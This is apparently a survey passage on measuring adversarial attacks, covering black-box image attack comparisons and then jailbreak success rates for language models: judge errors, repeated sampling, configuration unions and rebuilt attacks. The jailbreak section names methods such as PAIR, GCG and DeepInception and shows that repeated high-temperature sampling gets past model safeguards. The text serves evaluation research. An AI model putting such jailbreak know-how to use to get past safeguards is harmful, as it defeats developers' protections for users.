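HopSkipJump had a smaller median perturbation after 1,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' experiment than after 10,000 in Guo and colleagues' later one. A modest error in counting queries would not explain this difference. If the networks were equally robust, Guo and colleagues would have had to count each query more than ten times.

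At least two differences probably contributed, one that helped Boundary Attack and another that hurt HopSkipJump. Better step sizes could account for Boundary Attack's improvement. A fault in the later HopSkipJump code, or in the way it started, would fit that attack's poor result, but the results don't show that there was one. Guo and colleagues also ran a HopSkipJump version with a different step-size search, which did even worse (1.56 after 5,000 queries), but both versions could share the same fault. Running both sets of code on both networks from both kinds of starting point could show whether there was a fault, and would take eight runs per attack.

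For now, Boundary Attack's lead in the later paper is weak evidence that it is the better method. The earlier paper covers more models and datasets, but it also introduced HopSkipJump and ran Boundary Attack with suggested settings, so its results may exaggerate HopSkipJump's advantage.

Mahmood, Rathbun and their colleagues also write that HopSkipJump beats Boundary Attack on median perturbation size and success rate. They say this while describing how the attack works and give no figures, so they seem to be summarizing Chen and colleagues' results, and the claim shouldn't count as a second measurement.

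### Tables compiled from several papers

Surveys often collect results from many papers without running the attacks again. The Boundary Attack results show how much the outcome can depend on which papers a compiler uses. All four combinations below could appear in a table under "CIFAR-10, ResNet, untargeted ℓ2, 5,000 queries":

| Boundary Attack from | HopSkipJump from | Boundary median divided by HopSkipJump median |
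|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | 11.1 |
| Guo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | 4.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | 1.9 |
| Guo and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | 0.76 |

The two mixed rows don't describe any experiment that took place. Taking each attack's result from the paper that introduced it would also give a misleading result for Guo and colleagues' new attack. Its median of 0.59 after 5,000 queries is lower than every baseline's in their own paper, but almost three times HopSkipJump's 0.21 in Chen and colleagues' paper.

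The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of attacks even within one paper. After 5,000 queries, Guo and colleagues' attack had the smallest median perturbation but the lowest success rate at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It succeeded on 0.5% of images, while Boundary Attack succeeded on 26.2%. A table that combines medians from some papers with success rates from others could make either attack look better.

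*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) has an overview table that lists 19 methods with each one's date and general approach. The table is useful as a history of the field, but it has no column for what the attacker can see, which differs widely between methods. Elsewhere, the survey describes ZOO as needing the probabilities of all classes, Opt-Attack as needing only the label, and an attack by Papernot and colleagues as training a substitute model.

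Bhambri and colleagues also write that an attack is better if it needs fewer queries. This rule is sensible for attacks with the same access to the model, but if their overview had a column of published query counts, attacks would do well in it largely because they had access to more of the model's output. In the targeted setting Suya and colleagues examined, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to all the model's output probabilities succeeded on nearly all of them.

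Image size would also distort such a column. ZOO estimates how the output changes with each pixel value by querying the model with that value slightly higher and slightly lower. A full gradient therefore takes two queries per value, or 1,568 for an MNIST image and 301,056 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. ZOO avoids most of these queries by updating randomly chosen values, but a query count is still hard to interpret without knowing the dataset.

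Suya and colleagues make the same objection to two earlier surveys of black-box attacks, which identified the best attacks by comparing results from incompatible settings. A compiled table can still help a researcher decide which attacks to rerun. If it lists the eight conditions, readers can see which rows are comparable. Adding more papers doesn't average out the differences, because authors tend to choose settings that suit their own attack. And if a popular implementation of a baseline is faulty, the baseline will look weak in every paper that uses that implementation.

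### What to publish

A later reader could compare a new result with this one if the paper or its code repository included:

- the exact model file, with a hash of it and the measured clean accuracy, so that others can check that they loaded the same weights
- the number and hash of each test image, and the code that prepared the images
- the norm, the brightness range, and whether the attack rounded its output to whole brightness steps
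- everything the attacker could use, including surrogate models and starting images
- the goal and, for a targeted attack, the target class for each image
- the code revision, all settings, how the researchers chose them, and the random seeds
- the cost for each image, with failures included
- the perturbation size for each image, with clean errors marked as zero and failures as infinite

The distances for individual images are the most useful item because readers can calculate almost any summary or paired comparison from them. Cinà and colleagues store such results in JSON, a common text format, and record both the distance of the image that the attack returned and the best distance it found. A gap between the two reveals an attack that throws away good results. (Standard JSON has no value for infinity, so it's safer to mark failures in a separate field.)

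For attacks that improve gradually, saving the best distance at several points during the run helps. Chen and colleagues list medians at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, and Guo and colleagues list them at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000, so their tables overlap only at 5,000.

Distances also need enough digits to show how much two attacks differ. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report medians of 0.09 for SuperDeepFool and 0.10 for ALMA. Because these are rounded to two decimals, the unrounded medians could be almost identical or differ by more than 20%.

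Publishing the perturbations would let readers measure them in other norms and run the model to check that each attack succeeded. At four bytes per value, the perturbations for 1,000 images take up about 12 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and 600 megabytes for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels.

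## Success rates for attacks on language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. Papers on jailbreaks report attack success rates, as papers on images do, but they have no median perturbation size to report. The rate is usually the share of harmful requests on a fixed list for which the attack obtained a response that counts as a success.

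### Why prompts have no perturbation size

In image attacks, the limit on perturbation size is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a harmful response from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt was. So there is no original meaning for a limit to preserve, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. No particular number of changed words would separate a fair test from an unfair one.

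When attackers face no limits, a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text they supplied may well succeed without revealing a new weakness. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases. Rando and colleagues mention that the field could define bounded problems, for example by allowing only a prefix of fixed length. They think such well-defined problems would be more productive for scientific work, though most researchers have preferred to study unrestricted attackers.

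Success is also harder to establish than for images, because someone has to decide whether the response is harmful. *JailbreakBench* (2024) noted that there was no standard definition of a valid jailbreak, and *JailMeter* (2026) still calls the criteria and methods highly inconsistent. Reading thousands of responses by hand takes a lot of work, so most papers use an automated judge, usually another language model.

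### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. It estimates the probability that an attack succeeds on a request drawn from some wider population. Three things define that probability:

- the criterion for success
- the population of harmful requests
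- the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources

An experiment has only stand-ins for the first two. The judge replaces the criterion, and a list of requests replaces the population.

Two success rates can support a claim about which attack or model is better if they meet two conditions. First, the probabilities they estimate must be worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. A trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Second, the rates must be valid measurements of those probabilities.

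The second condition can fail when some of the requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, and found that models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. But one of the requests, for example, only asks for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

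Two papers define "top-1" success differently. In one, it is the share of requests on which at least one variant of the attack works. In the other, it is the success rate of the single best variant. If one variant works on only the first two of four requests and a second variant works on only the other two, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### Repeated tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

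1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For p = 10% and K = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, an older attack. Their attack got 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got one response. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these rates estimate different things, so they don't show which attack is more effective. A fairer comparison would give both attacks 392 responses per request.

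Chouldechova and colleagues also tested why Huang and colleagues' attack had a high success rate. The attack varies the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. One setting is the temperature, and raising it makes the choice more random. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 100 requests and 49 settings, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the success rate for one try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the success rate for the best of 49 tries rose with temperature.

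The two results fit together because the formula applies to each request separately. Suppose a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. The one-try rate is 20%, and 49 tries leave it at 20%. If every request instead has a 20% chance, the one-try rate is the same, but 49 tries succeed on practically all of them. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second pattern. Many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed. The gain therefore came mainly from combining random responses with many tries. (The smaller Llama 2 chat model showed a clearer rise in the one-try rate too.)

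Sending the same request repeatedly is a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests unchanged to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best of the 17 attacks reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Very high temperatures also produce garbled text, which a judge may mistake for compliance, and this part of Chouldechova and colleagues' analysis assumes that the judge makes no errors.

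### How judges distort the rate

Let α be the true success rate for one try. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable (α = 50%) and a judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the judge's TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first model's responses and 90% and 30% on the second's. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference in its errors.

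Repeated tries increase the effect of false acceptances on the success rate. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, an attack that makes 50 independent tries per request would have a measured success rate of 39% even if no response was harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured errors by automated judges with 6,642 human labels, covering responses from four models under five attack methods. An automated judge had marked all of these responses as harmful, but the human labellers agreed on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance.

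That doesn't mean judges are right only half the time in general, because the selection removed the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and left the responses that had already fooled one judge or were really harmful. But these are the responses that matter when an attack makes thousands of tries and any accepted response counts as a success. In one comparison, the attack that relies most on repeated sampling had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its accepted responses that were really harmful. This correction doesn't count successes that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses that judge rejected.

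### Eight attacks under three judging procedures

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with the same 50 requests for each. They judged the results in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. If an attack produces several responses, one such response is enough.
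- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, gives each response a risk score, and scores above 0.5 count. If there are several responses, a separate scoring model first picks the one to classify.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, follows the written instructions of an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. It decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise the published rule subtracts 2 from the sum of the ratings and divides by 8. The best response must score above 0.5, so its two ratings must add up to at least 7.

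The average success rates were 68.3% with keyword matching, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with Qwen3-30B. The table averages each attack's results over the three models.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
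| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The attack that uses low-resource languages ranks first under two procedures and last under the third. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for the classifier only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. DeepInception ranks last with the classifier and second with Qwen3-30B, so the classifier isn't simply the stricter of the two.

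Vicuna had the highest average success rate under every procedure, followed by Qwen3-8B and Llama 2. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, for example, the averages were 47%, 23% and 10%. In other comparisons, though, changing the judge has reversed the order of the models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

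Changing the number of tries also reversed the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, the rewriting attack originally had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception had 32%. Nguyen and colleagues raised DeepInception from one response per request to five, and cut rewriting from five searches of up to five rounds to a single search. DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses, because the change also removed four of rewriting's five starting points.

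In another test, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged. With one response each, no request succeeded under any scoring procedure. With 100 responses each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used, the success rates were 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Keyword matching therefore counted many false successes, but repetition does seem to have produced some real failures of the model's safeguards.

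Nguyen and colleagues make no claims of statistical significance. They ran the main experiment once and didn't validate Qwen3-30B as a judge, and two of the attacks also use that model to construct or select prompts. Small differences in the table mean little, such as the one-success gap between DeepInception and AutoDAN in the last column, but the fall from 144 successes out of 150 to four is far too large to be chance.

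Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the judges may define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses a better design, comparing six evaluation methods with human labels. Every method that needs a language model uses the same one, so differences between the methods can't come from the underlying model.

### Reporting more than the best configuration

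Many attacks have settings that the researcher must choose, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, want papers to report every configuration tested, together with the mean and the union. The union is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. They tested two attacks on 100 requests:

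| Attack and model | Configurations | Best | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |

Maple and colleagues agree that a report should include the best configuration's success rate, but they argue that it isn't the only rate that matters, because a real attacker need not use only that configuration. Different configurations succeed on different requests, so an attacker who tries several can succeed on more requests than with the best one alone. A defender who protects only against the best configuration would miss those extra requests.

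The union is easier to justify than the mean, because the mean depends on how many poor configurations the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, the six bijection configurations with one parameter at its highest value average 66%. The other 30 average 6%, which lowers the overall mean to 15.9%. Researchers who tested only the first six would have concluded that the attack was fairly consistent.

The union also has a weakness, because using 36 configurations gives the attack 36 tries at each request. Maple and colleagues generated one response per request and configuration, so their experiment can't show how much of the rise from 81% to 100% came from varying the configuration and how much from trying repeatedly. Running the best configuration 36 times on each request would give the right baseline.

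### Rebuilding attacks from papers

Faulty baseline code is a risk here as well. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code. One agent planned the implementation, another wrote it and a third checked it against the plan. The team rebuilt 30 attacks this way, 22 with help from the inventors' code and eight from the paper alone. They tested each attack on a model and dataset from its original paper, and used the same judge as that paper where they could.

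On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, partly because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual rates ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the average absolute difference was 5.7 points. Many of the rebuilt rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that they were measured on 50 requests. At a success rate of 80%, the sampling error for 50 requests is about ±11 points, which is enough to explain a typical difference.

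Six attacks initially fell short of their published success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. After a second agent compared their code with the plan and any original code and made repairs, five of the six improved and the average gap shrank to 7.6 points. Fang and colleagues conclude that most of the shortfall came from the implementation, especially small mismatches in prompt structure, control flow and retry rules. The sixth attack, ISA, stayed at 56%, compared with a published 72%. The researchers found that its core logic already matched the original, and they suspect the gap comes from details such as message formatting, default response lengths, the judge's instructions and differences between model providers.

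The repair step ran only when a rebuilt attack's success rate was more than 10 points below the published rate. It did not run for attacks that exceeded their published rates, although one did so by 20 points. Fang and colleagues attribute that excess partly to more reliable retries. Repairing only the low results raised the overall average by roughly 2 points, so the figure of 0.26 makes the agreement look better than it would have if high results had been repaired too.

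Five attacks were rebuilt twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code. Their average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with a published average of 77.0%. Access to the code raised one attack's success rate by 48.6 percentage points. A baseline reimplemented from a paper's description can therefore be far too weak, as with the image attacks in DeepSec.

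### Which lessons carry over from images

Most of the conditions for comparing image attacks also apply to language models, but some are harder to meet. Companies often update closed models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues note, so a researcher may be unable to rerun a baseline on the same version. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open models with fixed weights.

Requests that succeed without an attack are like images that a classifier gets wrong before any perturbation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps the comparison between a baseline and an attack for this reason, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unchanged requests as many tries as the attack gets.

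Unlike image results, success rates for attacks on language models can be wrong in either direction. A higher rate may come from a stronger attack or from a judge that counts more harmless responses as successes. Keeping the best result from many runs is safe for images, but for text it also collects the judge's mistakes. The measurement therefore has to include human checks of the selected responses.

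The nearest equivalent of a robustness curve is a plot of the success rate against the number of tries, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend. It would also give a median, the number of tries at which half of the requests have succeeded. Unlike a perturbation size, that number measures the attacker's effort, but one try can take far more effort with one attack than with another.
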